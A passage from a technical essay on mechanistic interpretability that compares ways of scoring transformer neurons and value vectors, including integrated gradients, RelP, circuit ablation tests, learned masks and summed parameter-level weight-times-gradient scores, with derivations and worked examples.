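This is the direct logit contribution from the previous section with $g$ in place of the token's column $u_w$. To first order, $g$ describes the combined effect of all the remaining layers and the final projection on a vector, whereas $u_w$ covers only the final projection. In the last layer, $g$ and $u_w$ agree apart from the final rescaling. In earlier layers, a value vector whose top tokens make no sense can still score highly if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

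The approximation is inaccurate where the target score levels off. Suppose only two answers are possible and a single value vector supplies the right answer's entire lead, a logit difference of 4. The right answer's log-probability is −0.018 with the vector and −0.693 without it, so the total effect is 0.675. But at a lead of 4, the log-probability has a slope of only 0.018 per unit of logit, so coefficient × gradient gives about 0.07, roughly a ninth of the total effect. Using the slope at a lead of zero instead gives 2.0, about three times the total effect.

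If the target score is the logit difference itself, ablation and both gradients give 4. This agreement is a good reason to prefer logit differences when using gradients, though they don't remove curvature that arises in the layers between the neuron and the output.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients originated in 2017 as a way to score a network's inputs. It replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the way from the comparison state to the actual value. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to feed-forward neurons in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence, with the probability of the correct answer as the target score. For a comparison state of zero, their formula is

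$$IG_i = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial m_i}(\alpha m_i)\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, neuron $i$'s coefficient goes from zero to its actual value and all the others in its layer stay where they are. Substituting $z = \alpha m_i$ gives

$$IG_i = \int_0^{m_i} \frac{dT}{dz}\,dz = T(m_i) - T(0),$$

which is exactly the effect of zero ablation, however curved $T$ is. For a coefficient that moves alone, then, integrated gradients is a slow way to do ablation. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, each of which needs a gradient, whereas ablation needs one extra forward pass. The sum isn't even exact. In the two-answer example, their procedure of taking the slope at the end of each step gives 0.63 with 20 steps and 0.58 with ten, against a true value of 0.675.

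The method only saves work if many coefficients move at once. One can scale all $n$ coefficients in a layer together:

$$IG_i^{\text{layer}} = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial m_i}(\alpha m_1, \dots, \alpha m_n)\,d\alpha.$$

Each step now yields a gradient for every neuron in the layer, so 20 steps are enough to score them all. The scores also satisfy conservation, since they add up to the effect of setting the whole layer's coefficients to zero. But a neuron's score no longer equals the effect of removing that neuron.

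If two neurons only work together, with $T = m_1 m_2$, $m_1 = 2$ and $m_2 = 3$, the target score is 6. Ablating either neuron reduces it to 0, so each has a total effect of 6. Along the shared path, each gets a score of 3. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the loss from removing one neuron and the second measures that neuron's share of the joint product. If either neuron alone were enough, the ablation effects would be near zero, lower than the shared-path scores, which would still divide the credit between the neurons.

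So it matters which version produced the published results on "knowledge neurons". Dai and colleagues' formula changes one coefficient at a time, but their running time suggests that they used the shared path, which scales a whole layer at once. They report an average of 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for one fact, using nine prompts and BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons (36,864 in total). With 20 steps along each path, changing each coefficient separately would have taken 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million gradient calculations. That is about half a million per second, far more than their V100 GPUs could manage. Scaling whole layers takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 calculations, or about 160 per second, which is realistic.

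The same arithmetic applies to *knowledge neurons*, a public re-implementation with a stated run time of about a day on a decent GPU for the full dataset of roughly 250,000 prompts. Both programs almost certainly scale whole layers. If they do, their scores are shares of a layer's effect rather than ablation effects.

The online essay *Interpretability* gives a principled argument for the shared path. It starts from a 2004 theorem by Friedman that any attribution method satisfying four basic axioms must work by following a path. It then sketches a proof that only the straight path gives consistent results when the layer's coordinates change. The argument is stronger for the residual stream than for neurons, because the activation function already singles out the neurons' coordinates.

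Another family of methods shifts the input token vectors in steps from the counterfactual prompt's to the original prompt's, and lets the neurons' coefficients change in response. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's coefficient during that step, then adds up the products. A common shortcut multiplies the average gradient by the coefficient's total change. The shortcut is accurate if the coefficient changes at a steady rate, but if a neuron switches on suddenly near the end of the path, its credit is based on gradients from before it was active. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled version, and note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

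### RelP

Arora and colleagues prefer a score called RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025 and Arora's team developed at about the same time. RelP also multiplies a coefficient by a gradient, but it changes the backward pass that calculates the gradient. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, RelP treats parts of three nonlinear operations as constants, fixed at the values they had on the prompt.

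| Operation | What it computes | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, the normalisation step | The vector divided by its root mean square | The divisor |
| SiLU, in the gate | $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier tokens | The weights |

Freezing the sigmoid in SiLU can recover effects that an ordinary gradient misses. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at $z = -1.28$, where its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient therefore assigns no credit to the earlier neurons that pushed $z$ down to this point, although the gate factor would have been zero if $z$ had stayed at zero. With the sigmoid frozen at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by $z$ gives −0.28, the function's whole output.

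One nonlinearity remains in a gated layer, the product of the gate and up factors. With $s$ for the frozen sigmoid, the coefficient is $m = s\,(x \cdot \mathrm{gate})(x \cdot \mathrm{up})$. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives

$$x \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x} = s\,(x \cdot \mathrm{gate})(x \cdot \mathrm{up}) + s\,(x \cdot \mathrm{gate})(x \cdot \mathrm{up}) = 2m.$$

When two factors are multiplied, each receives credit for the entire product, so the total is double what it should be. A path through ten gated layers would get 1,024 times its proper credit. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at each such multiplication, which Arora and colleagues call the half rule. Each layer then passes back as much credit as it receives, so RelP satisfies conservation without integration.

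Conservation here holds from one layer to the next, but the scores of all neurons in the model needn't add up to the target score. A neuron in layer 20 passes its credit back to the neurons in layer 5 that helped to activate it, and that credit counts again in their scores.

Freezing the attention weights and the normalisation divisor also makes RelP miss any effect a neuron has by changing which earlier token an attention head attends to, or by changing the size of the residual stream and hence the divisor. Unlike coefficient × gradient, a RelP score is therefore not an approximation to the total effect, even for tiny changes. The case for using RelP depends on whether ablating the neurons it selects matters in the original model.

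### Testing a set of neurons

Researchers call a set of units that accounts for a behaviour, together with the connections between them, a circuit. Arora and colleagues judge a circuit by two ablation tests. Let $T(M)$ be the average target score of the intact model, $T(\varnothing)$ the score when every coefficient takes its average value, $T(C)$ the score when only the neurons in circuit $C$ keep their actual coefficients, and $T(\overline{C})$ the score when only the neurons outside it do. Then

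$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{T(C) - T(\varnothing)}{T(M) - T(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{T(\overline{C}) - T(\varnothing)}{T(M) - T(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a lower score is better. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.65 and the model without the circuit gives 0.85, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Both tests are necessary because a circuit can reproduce the behaviour by itself even when other neurons could also produce it without the circuit.

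Arora and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 3.1 8B using subject-verb agreement. Each item pairs a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", which requires "have", with one about a single secretary, which requires "has". The target score is the difference between the two verbs' logits. Each unit is one neuron's coefficient at one token position. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers scored the units on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

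Their first comparison was between scoring coefficients and scoring the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs. With integrated gradients, circuits made of coefficients were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. This makes sense, since each output coordinate is a sum over all of the layer's value vectors, and no activation function acts on it separately. Earlier circuit studies had compared "neurons" with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few, hopefully interpretable, features. Neurons did poorly in those comparisons partly because the studies represented them with output coordinates rather than coefficients.

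The second comparison was between two scoring methods, RelP and integrated gradients. RelP reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 coefficients, fewer than integrated gradients needed and about as few as the best sparse autoencoder circuits. It took one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten. Ten passes are too few to move hundreds of thousands of coefficients one at a time, so integrated gradients must use a shared path too, even though its formula shows a single coefficient moving. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without the paired sentences, using zero as the comparison state.

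Two hundred is a small number of coefficients, but the test makes a small number easier to reach. Arora and colleagues ablate only feed-forward coefficients, so the attention layers still work. The neurons outside the circuit are held at their average values over sentences of the same kind, and these averages contain whatever the model needs to predict a verb. The 200 coefficients therefore only have to determine whether that verb is "has" or "have". They are probably a small part of what the model uses to continue such a sentence.

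It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the frozen operations. The agreement experiments compare RelP with integrated gradients but not with plain coefficient × gradient, which takes as much compute as RelP. Arora and colleagues did compare all three on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for circuit-finding methods. The units there are connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the error measure is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over circuits of different sizes. RelP and the plain gradient both averaged 0.08, and integrated gradients averaged 0.10. RelP's advantage may be greater for single neurons, where gradients are more prone to error, but these results don't show whether it is.

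The selected neurons do at least make sense for the task. In sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, the high-scoring neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and respond to grammatical number. One in layer 17 has high coefficients on plural nouns in several languages. At the last token before the verb, the top neurons are in layers 29 to 31.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 questions of this type, changing the coefficient of just one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. The evidence for these neurons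 is good because it comes from intervention. The division into steps is less secure, because it depends on choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions, and because changing the group labelled "state" did not alter the model's top answer.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, explicitly treat RelP scores as hypotheses. They study subject-verb agreement in Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. They rank neurons by RelP, then test sets of them with two interventions. A set is necessary to the extent that replacing its coefficients with averages removes the model's preference for the correct verb. It is sufficient to the extent that swapping in its coefficients from a matching sentence, with a plural subject instead of a singular one, changes the preference as much as changing the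 sentence itself would. They prefer this to faithfulness, which requires ablating everything outside the set, because it is often unclear what "everything" should include.

In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons at the subject that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They estimated its size at 42 neurons at training step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the earlier 42, and 20 were among the later 41. The top of the ranking thus seems more stable than the size of the circuit, which depends heavily on the threshold. For the finished model, they found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal.

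### Learned masks

The scores above are less suited to building circuits because they evaluate each neuron while the rest of the model is intact, or at points along a path where all coefficients have shrunk equally. A faithfulness test removes nearly everything except the circuit, and a neuron may matter much more or much less then. Learned masks address this by training the scores on the test itself. A mask assigns each component a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the component's own value and 0 replaces it.

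Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, is a method of this kind. (Only the first author is shared with the RelP experiments.) It gives each component a score $s_i$, initially zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Turn the scores into mask values $\alpha_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k)$, with the constant $c_k$ chosen so that the mask values add up to $k$.
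3. Run the model with each component set to $\alpha_i$ times the value it computes plus $(1 - \alpha_i)$ times its value on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve it.

The sigmoid makes this a soft top-$k$ mask. It favours the $k$ components with the highest scores but partly lets the others through, so gradients can reach all of the scores. A larger budget raises $c_k$, which raises every mask value, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. One training run therefore produces a ranking that one can cut off at any size. Older mask methods add a penalty for large circuits and have to train a separate mask for each size. Arora and colleagues estimate that this takes about 50 times as much computation as their method.

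The connection with integrated gradients appears in the first training step. All scores are zero at that point, so all mask values are equal, and every component sits the same fraction of the way between its counterfactual and its actual value. This is a point on the shared path. The gradient that reaches $s_i$ is

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(A_i - \overline{A}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the common mask value, $A_i$ is the component's change in value times its gradient at that point, and $\overline{A}$ is the average over all components. Because the budget is random, averaging over it means averaging along the path. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are thus those of integrated gradients, with the mean subtracted and some points on the path weighted more than others. From the second step onward the mask values diverge. The method then evaluates components in a model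 that has already lost part of what it currently ranks low, which integrated gradients never does.

Subtracting the mean also stops the scores from satisfying conservation. Arora and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They cite a theorem by Bilodeau and others that a method whose scores satisfy conservation and linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. Integrated gradients is such a method. The theorem covers the worst case, and the agreement results above are much better than chance, but it is still a reason not to trust a score just because its axioms are attractive.

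On the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The reduced models therefore favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the method leaves out components that work against that answer. This is a real achievement if the goal is to find which components support an answer, but a poor sign if the circuit is meant to behave like the model.

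Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and mostly reflects large circuits. They add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the original answer stays ahead of the counterfactual one and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, the method's lead over integrated gradients shrinks, and integrated gradients is slightly ahead for some types of component. Sampling small budgets more often during training restores the lead but somewhat lowers the score on the first measure. The leaderboard score is also for connections between large components. For single neurons, Arora and colleagues ran their own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 5,000 training steps per task. The method therefore needs far more compute than RelP, which takes a single backward pass, but still much less than ablating every neuron.

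Arora and colleagues also use the method on weights, to find out which of the changes made during fine-tuning a behaviour depends on.

Their comparison of rankings is the most relevant result for value vectors. Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods give largely similar rankings of attention heads but different rankings of feed-forward layers. The stronger methods, including one-at-a-time replacement with counterfactual values, give feed-forward rankings closer to Matryoshka Attribution's. The comparison treats each feed-forward layer as one unit, so it can't show how far rankings of single neurons diverge. But it suggests that the choice of scoring method matters most in the layers that contain value vectors, and that plain-gradient rankings need an ablation check there even if they have proved reliable for attention heads.

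## Adding parameter scores up to a value-vector score

Most methods for scoring individual parameters come from work that changes models rather than explains them. Pruning shrinks a model by deleting the parameters that matter least. Unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples, so it has to find the parameters that carry that influence. In continual learning, a model learns one task after another, and the training method tries to protect the parameters that earlier tasks depend on.

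Pruning often needs a score for each whole neuron, because zeroing scattered parameters does little to speed up a model on ordinary hardware. Researchers have tried several ways of adding up parameter scores, which can rank different value vectors highest. One way is to sum the signed scores of a value vector's own parameters, which gives exactly the coefficient × gradient score from the previous section.

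### Scores for single parameters

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) sorts measures of parameter importance into three families, based on magnitude, gradients and curvature. A parameter's magnitude is the same for every prompt, so we can't use it to attribute a behaviour to the parameter. Curvature takes a lot of computation in a large model. Most of the methods below therefore start from the gradient.

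Weight × gradient estimates the effect of setting one parameter $\theta$ to zero:

$$T(\theta) - T(0) \approx \theta\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial \theta}.$$

This is the same first-order approximation as coefficient × gradient, with a parameter in place of a coefficient. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) call scores of this form synaptic saliency in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. They point out that Skeletonization, one of the first pruning algorithms, already used such a score. Helpful parameters have negative scores when $T$ is the training loss, as it usually is in pruning, and positive scores when $T$ is a target score such as a logit difference.

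A parameter has the same value on every prompt, so a counterfactual prompt can't supply a replacement value. The replacement is normally zero. The main alternative is the parameter's value in an earlier version of the model, such as the one before fine-tuning.

The squared gradient is $(\partial T/\partial\theta)^2$, averaged over many examples. If $T$ is the log-probability of outputs sampled from the model, this average is the parameter's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The entry measures how much a small change in the parameter would alter the model's predictions. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method in continual learning, uses it to set how strongly to penalize changes to each parameter. The squared gradient isn't multiplied by the parameter's own value, so a parameter that equals zero, and contributes nothing, can still score highly.

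Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the target score at the output and passes it backwards, dividing the amount at each unit among whatever contributed to that unit's value. Usually only activations receive a share, but Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, also give shares to the parameters, which produces parameter-level relevance scores.

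### From parameters to the neuron

Let $m_{i,t}$ be neuron $i$'s coefficient at token $t$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the target score with respect to the layer's output at that token. The $d$-th entry of the value vector, $v_{i,d}$, affects only coordinate $d$ of the output, but it does so at every token. Its gradient is therefore a sum over tokens:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial v_{i,d}} = \sum_t m_{i,t}\, g_{t,d}.$$

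Multiplying by $v_{i,d}$ and adding over all entries gives

$$\sum_d v_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial v_{i,d}} = \sum_t m_{i,t}\,(v_i \cdot g_t) = \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial m_{i,t}}.$$

The last step uses the relation $\partial T/\partial m_{i,t} = v_i \cdot g_t$ from the previous section. The signed sum of weight × gradient over a value vector's entries therefore equals the neuron's coefficient × gradient, summed over tokens. This equality is exact for every activation function, with or without gating, because the layer's output is linear in the value vectors however the model computes the coefficients.

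Adding 4,096 parameter scores with their signs therefore gives a number that can be computed directly from the neuron's coefficient and one gradient. *GLASS* (2025), a method for skipping neurons while a model runs, derives a neuron's score this way, from a first-order expansion in its coefficient. Working from parameters is convenient because training software already computes their gradients and one doesn't have to record the coefficients. But the software sums those gradients over tokens, so one can't recover each token's contribution.

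The same derivation shows why squared gradients are a poor choice for value vectors. At a single token, they add up to

$$\sum_d \left(m_i\, g_d\right)^2 = m_i^2\,\lVert g \rVert^2.$$

The value vector $v_i$ does not appear in this score. All neurons in the layer share the same $g$, so the score ranks them by the size of their coefficients, regardless of what they write. That ranking was the worst of the eight in Yu and Ananiadou's comparison. With several tokens, the sum becomes $\lVert \sum_t m_{i,t}\, g_t \rVert^2$, which still doesn't depend directly on the direction of $v_i$.

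### Removing the whole vector

Weight × gradient is only a first-order estimate, but an integral makes it exact. Replace $v_i$ by $\alpha v_i$ and let $\alpha$ go from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the target score changes at the rate $\sum_d v_{i,d}\,\partial T/\partial v_{i,d}$, with the gradient taken at $\alpha v_i$. Integrating both sides gives

$$\sum_d v_{i,d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial v_{i,d}}(\alpha v_i)\, d\alpha = T(v_i) - T(0).$$

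The right-hand side is the effect of deleting the vector, however nonlinear $T$ is. Since $m_{i,t}(\alpha v_i) = (\alpha m_{i,t})\,v_i$, shrinking the vector is the same as shrinking the neuron's coefficient at every token at once. Deleting the vector is therefore the same as zero-ablating the neuron at every token.

Ablation gives the same total with less computation, as it does when integrated gradients is applied to a single coefficient. The integral is worth the extra computation only for someone who also wants the individual parameter scores, or who shrinks many vectors together and accepts scores that are shares of their joint effect.

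In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) use the same idea to simplify their calculations. They follow each neuron with a gate that multiplies its output by a constant $z = 1$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ equals the signed sum of weight × gradient over the weights that produce the neuron's output. For a value vector, the gate is $\alpha$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ is the signed sum derived above.

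### A worked example

In a small example with one token, a layer has three neurons and two output coordinates. The gradient at the layer's output is $g = (1, 2)$. The value vectors are $v_1 = (3, -1)$ with coefficient 2, $v_2 = (1, 1)$ with coefficient 1, and $v_3 = (0, 1)$ with coefficient 0.5.

For $v_1$, the parameter gradients are $2 \times (1, 2) = (2, 4)$. Multiplying each gradient by its parameter gives scores of 6 and −4. The parameters of $v_2$ score 1 and 2, and those of $v_3$ score 0 and 1. The table shows six ways to turn these numbers into a score for each vector.

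| Rule | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Square of the signed sum | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Absolute sum | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 52 | 5 | 1 |
| Largest absolute parameter score | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of squared gradients | 20 | 5 | 1.25 |

The first two rules rank $v_2$ highest, and the others rank $v_1$ highest. To check them, suppose the target score is exactly the first output coordinate plus twice the second. The layer's output is $(7, -0.5)$, so the score is 6. Removing $v_1$ alone lowers it to 4, removing $v_2$ alone lowers it to 3, and removing $v_3$ alone lowers it to 5. The signed sums of 2, 3 and 1 therefore equal the true effects, and they satisfy conservation because they add up to 6.

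Deleting only the first parameter of $v_1$ lowers the target score by 6, and deleting only the second raises it by 4. Deleting the whole vector does both, for a net drop of 2, so the absolute sum of 10 doesn't correspond to the effect of any deletion. Squaring the signed sum accounts for this cancellation but discards the sign, so a vector with a signed sum of −3, which works against the behaviour, would tie with $v_2$.

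The difference between the rules is larger in a real model, because a value vector has thousands of entries. Suppose each of 4,096 parameter scores has the same size $a$. The absolute sum is $4{,}096\,a$, whatever the signs. The signed sum is also $4{,}096\,a$ if the vector points in the same direction as the gradient, but its size is typically around $\sqrt{4{,}096}\,a = 64\,a$ if the signs are random. The absolute sum gives both vectors the same score, although one has about 64 times the effect of the other. It mostly reflects the sizes of the vector, its coefficient and the gradient, and hardly reflects whether the vector and the gradient are aligned.

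Even so, several methods drop the signs. Molchanov and colleagues define both the square of the sum, which they call the group contribution, and the sum of squares. *NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) prunes language models by absolute sums. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) averages the $h$ largest absolute parameter scores of each neuron. With $h = 1$, this is the "largest absolute parameter score" in the table, and with $h = 2$ the three vectors would score 5, 1.5 and 0.5. Averaging a fixed number of scores stops neurons from scoring higher just because they have more parameters, but it gives a low score to a vector whose effect is spread evenly over many entries.

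Ai and colleagues use the absolute sum because they want a pruned model that one can train further, and training adjusts each parameter separately. They prove that if the pruned neurons' absolute sums are small in total, pruning only slightly changes the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that approximates how a network's outputs respond to training. Small signed sums would not guarantee this, because two large parameter scores that cancel now can stop cancelling once training moves one of the parameters. The bound is loose, since it grows with the square root of the number of parameters. It also concerns what later training could do to the model, so it isn't needed when scoring a current behaviour.

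Adding the scores of different vectors is a separate matter, because vectors interact and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 50 groups of 100 neurons. The effects of ablating the neurons separately had a negative sum in every group, but ablating all 100 together had a positive effect in 90% of the groups.

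### Cancellation across tokens

Contributions from different tokens can also cancel within each parameter's score, before the scores are added up. Take a value vector $(1, 1)$ with a coefficient of 1 at two tokens. At the first token the gradient is $(2, 3)$, so the vector contributes $+5$. At the second the gradient is $(-2, -3)$, so it contributes $-5$. Both tokens use the same two parameters, so each parameter's gradient is summed over the tokens, giving $2 - 2 = 0$ and $3 - 3 = 0$. Every parameter score is therefore zero, and so are the signed sum, the absolute sum and the sum of squares, even though the neuron has a considerable effect at each token.

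To first order, a score of zero is correct for the effect of deleting the vector, because deletion removes both the helpful and the harmful contribution. It doesn't show whether the neuron matters at the first token, which someone might want to know because, for example, the subject of the sentence is there. That requires calculating coefficient × gradient separately at each token. The absolute values of those two scores add up to 10, which correctly marks the neuron as active in the computation but doesn't measure the effect of deletion.

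*MuCRASP* (2026), a pruning method for models that reason about images and text, deals with part of the problem. Its general formula computes a separate gradient for the loss on each output token, takes the absolute value of the signed sum for that token, and adds up the results. This prevents effects on different predictions from cancelling, but a neuron's effects at two earlier positions on the same prediction can still cancel. The method's formula for feed-forward neurons doesn't separate the predictions, because it adds absolute parameter scores based on the gradient of the overall loss.

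*pTNAS* (Xing, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that stops cancellation between examples. The score is meant to predict which network designs will do well on tabular data before they are trained. For each neuron and each example, it multiplies the activation by the absolute value of its gradient, explicitly so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. Its ranking of designs had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with their performance after training, compared with 0.74 for the best parameter-level score and 0.38 for one based on Fisher information. This is weak evidence for scoring neurons rather than parameters, because the score also corrects for each layer's width and sensitivity, and ranking untrained networks is a different task from ranking the neurons of a trained one.

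### Key vectors and double counting

The sums so far cover only the value vector's own parameters. Pruning methods usually add the key vectors' parameters too, because they delete all of a neuron's parameters at once. *DepGraph* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains that making the weight matrices smaller requires removing the neuron's row from one matrix and its column from the next, because otherwise their dimensions would no longer match. The paper also warns that importance scores estimated on different layers are probably not additive, because the layers' weights differ in distribution and magnitude.

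The warning is about scores based on the size of the weights. Weight × gradient puts every parameter on the scale of the target score, but adding key and value scores then counts the same effect more than once, which can be proved in a few lines.

Start with an ungated neuron at one token. Let $z = x \cdot k$ be the input to the activation function, $m = f(z)$ the coefficient, and $a = \partial T/\partial m$ the gradient with respect to it. The value vector's signed sum is $a\,m = a f(z)$. For the key vector, the chain rule gives $\partial T/\partial k_j = a f'(z)\,x_j$, so

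$$\sum_j k_j\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial k_j} = a f'(z) \sum_j k_j x_j = a f'(z)\, z.$$

The two sums are equal whenever $z f'(z) = f(z)$. This holds for ReLU, for leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero), and for a layer with no activation function.

This is Tanaka and colleagues' conservation theorem. For such activation functions, the weight × gradient scores of the parameters leading into a hidden neuron, including any bias, have the same total as those of the parameters leading out of it. In a network made only of such neurons, every set of parameters that exactly separates the input from the output therefore has the same total score. Adding up the scores from every layer of a simple ten-layer network would give ten times the proper total.

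Tanaka and colleagues wanted to explain why some methods for pruning untrained networks delete an entire layer. If every layer has the same total score, the largest layer has the lowest average score per parameter. A single threshold for the whole network then removes that layer's parameters first, and a high enough threshold removes all of them. The same effect would distort a comparison of single parameters across layers of different sizes.

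A transformer doesn't satisfy the theorem as a whole, because attention and normalisation lack the required property. But part of the equality for single neurons carries over to gated layers. Write the coefficient as $m = s(p)\,q$, with $p = x \cdot \mathrm{gate}$ and $q = x \cdot \mathrm{up}$. The up vector's signed sum is

$$\sum_j \mathrm{up}_j\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial\, \mathrm{up}_j} = a\, s(p) \sum_j \mathrm{up}_j\, x_j = a\, s(p)\, q = a\, m.$$

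This is the value vector's signed sum again, whatever the function $s$ is. One could have predicted this from the fact that doubling the up vector and halving the value vector leaves the output unchanged. The gate vector's signed sum is $a\,s'(p)\,p\,q$, which equals $a\,m$ only if $p\,s'(p) = s(p)$, as with ReLU. For SiLU, it is the value vector's sum multiplied by

$$\frac{p\,s'(p)}{s(p)} = 1 + p\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(p)\bigr).$$

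The factor is 1.27 at $p = 1$, 1.14 at $p = 3$, and 0 at $p = -1.28$, where SiLU has its minimum. At $p = -3$ it is −1.86, so the gate vector seems to oppose a behaviour that the value vector supports.

Each of these scores is a reasonable estimate for its own vector, but their total isn't an estimate for the neuron. Setting any one of the gate, up and value vectors to zero removes the neuron's whole contribution, so setting all three to zero removes no more. In the worked example, $v_1$ has a signed sum of 2. If the layer were gated with ReLU, the three vectors' scores would add up to 6, and the total for the layer would be 18 instead of 6.

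With ReLU, including the key vectors' parameters triples every neuron's score, so the ranking stays the same. With SiLU, the total is 3.14 times the value vector's score at $p = 3$ but 0.14 times at $p = -3$, so two neurons that contribute equally to the target score can have totals that differ by a factor of more than twenty. Attributing a behaviour should therefore involve adding up only the value vector's parameters.

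Absolute sums don't duplicate each other in this way. The value vector's absolute sum depends on cancellation in what the neuron writes, and the up vector's depends on cancellation in what it reads. Suppose $x \cdot \mathrm{up}$ is 2 because some terms add up to 10 and others to −8. The up vector's absolute sum is then nine times the size of its signed sum, even if the value vector's terms don't cancel. Ai and colleagues add absolute sums over all three vectors, which combines these different quantities into one number.

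### Relevance that is conserved by construction

Relevance propagation avoids counting an effect twice by dividing the credit at each multiplication. RelP, for example, halves the gradient at the product of the gate and up factors. Liu and colleagues similarly split the relevance of the product of a weight and an activation equally between the two.

Let $o_d$ be coordinate $d$ of the layer's output at one token, and $R_d$ the relevance that later layers have passed back to it. The formula for a value vector's parameter is then

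$$R(v_{i,d}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m_i\, v_{i,d}\,\frac{R_d}{o_d}.$$

This is half of weight × gradient, with $R_d/o_d$ in place of the gradient. The sum over the entries of $v_i$ is half the neuron's total credit, and the other half goes to the coefficient. In an ungated layer without biases, the coefficient's half is then split equally between the key vector and the layer's input, so each receives a quarter of the total.

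In the worked example, if $R_d$ equals the gradient times the output, the two coordinates have relevances of 7 and −1. The three value vectors receive 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and their coefficients receive the same amounts, so all six scores add up to 6. No relevance is counted twice, and the value vectors rank in the same order as they do by signed sum.

Conservation fixes the total score but not how to divide it. Splitting it in half is a convention, and a rule that gave the value vector all or none of it would also conserve the total. The scores can also be numerically unstable, because when large contributions cancel and leave an output coordinate close to zero, the ratio $R_d/o_d$ can become very large, and so can the scores of all the parameters that write to that coordinate.

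Liu and colleagues use the parameter scores to slow down training on the parameters that earlier tasks relied on. When they trained all of GPT-2's parameters on ten tasks in sequence, their method reached an average accuracy of 7.9%. Training without protection reached 5.9%, and EWC, which uses squared gradients, reached 0.1%. EWC did far worse than no protection, which suggests that its penalty was badly tuned, although Liu and colleagues blame poor estimates of Fisher information. The two methods also differ in how they protect parameters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether relevance works better than squared gradients. It also doesn't test conserved scores, because Liu and colleagues compress the raw relevances with a logarithm, rescale them and average only the highest values for each parameter before using them.

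### Experiments that compare the rules

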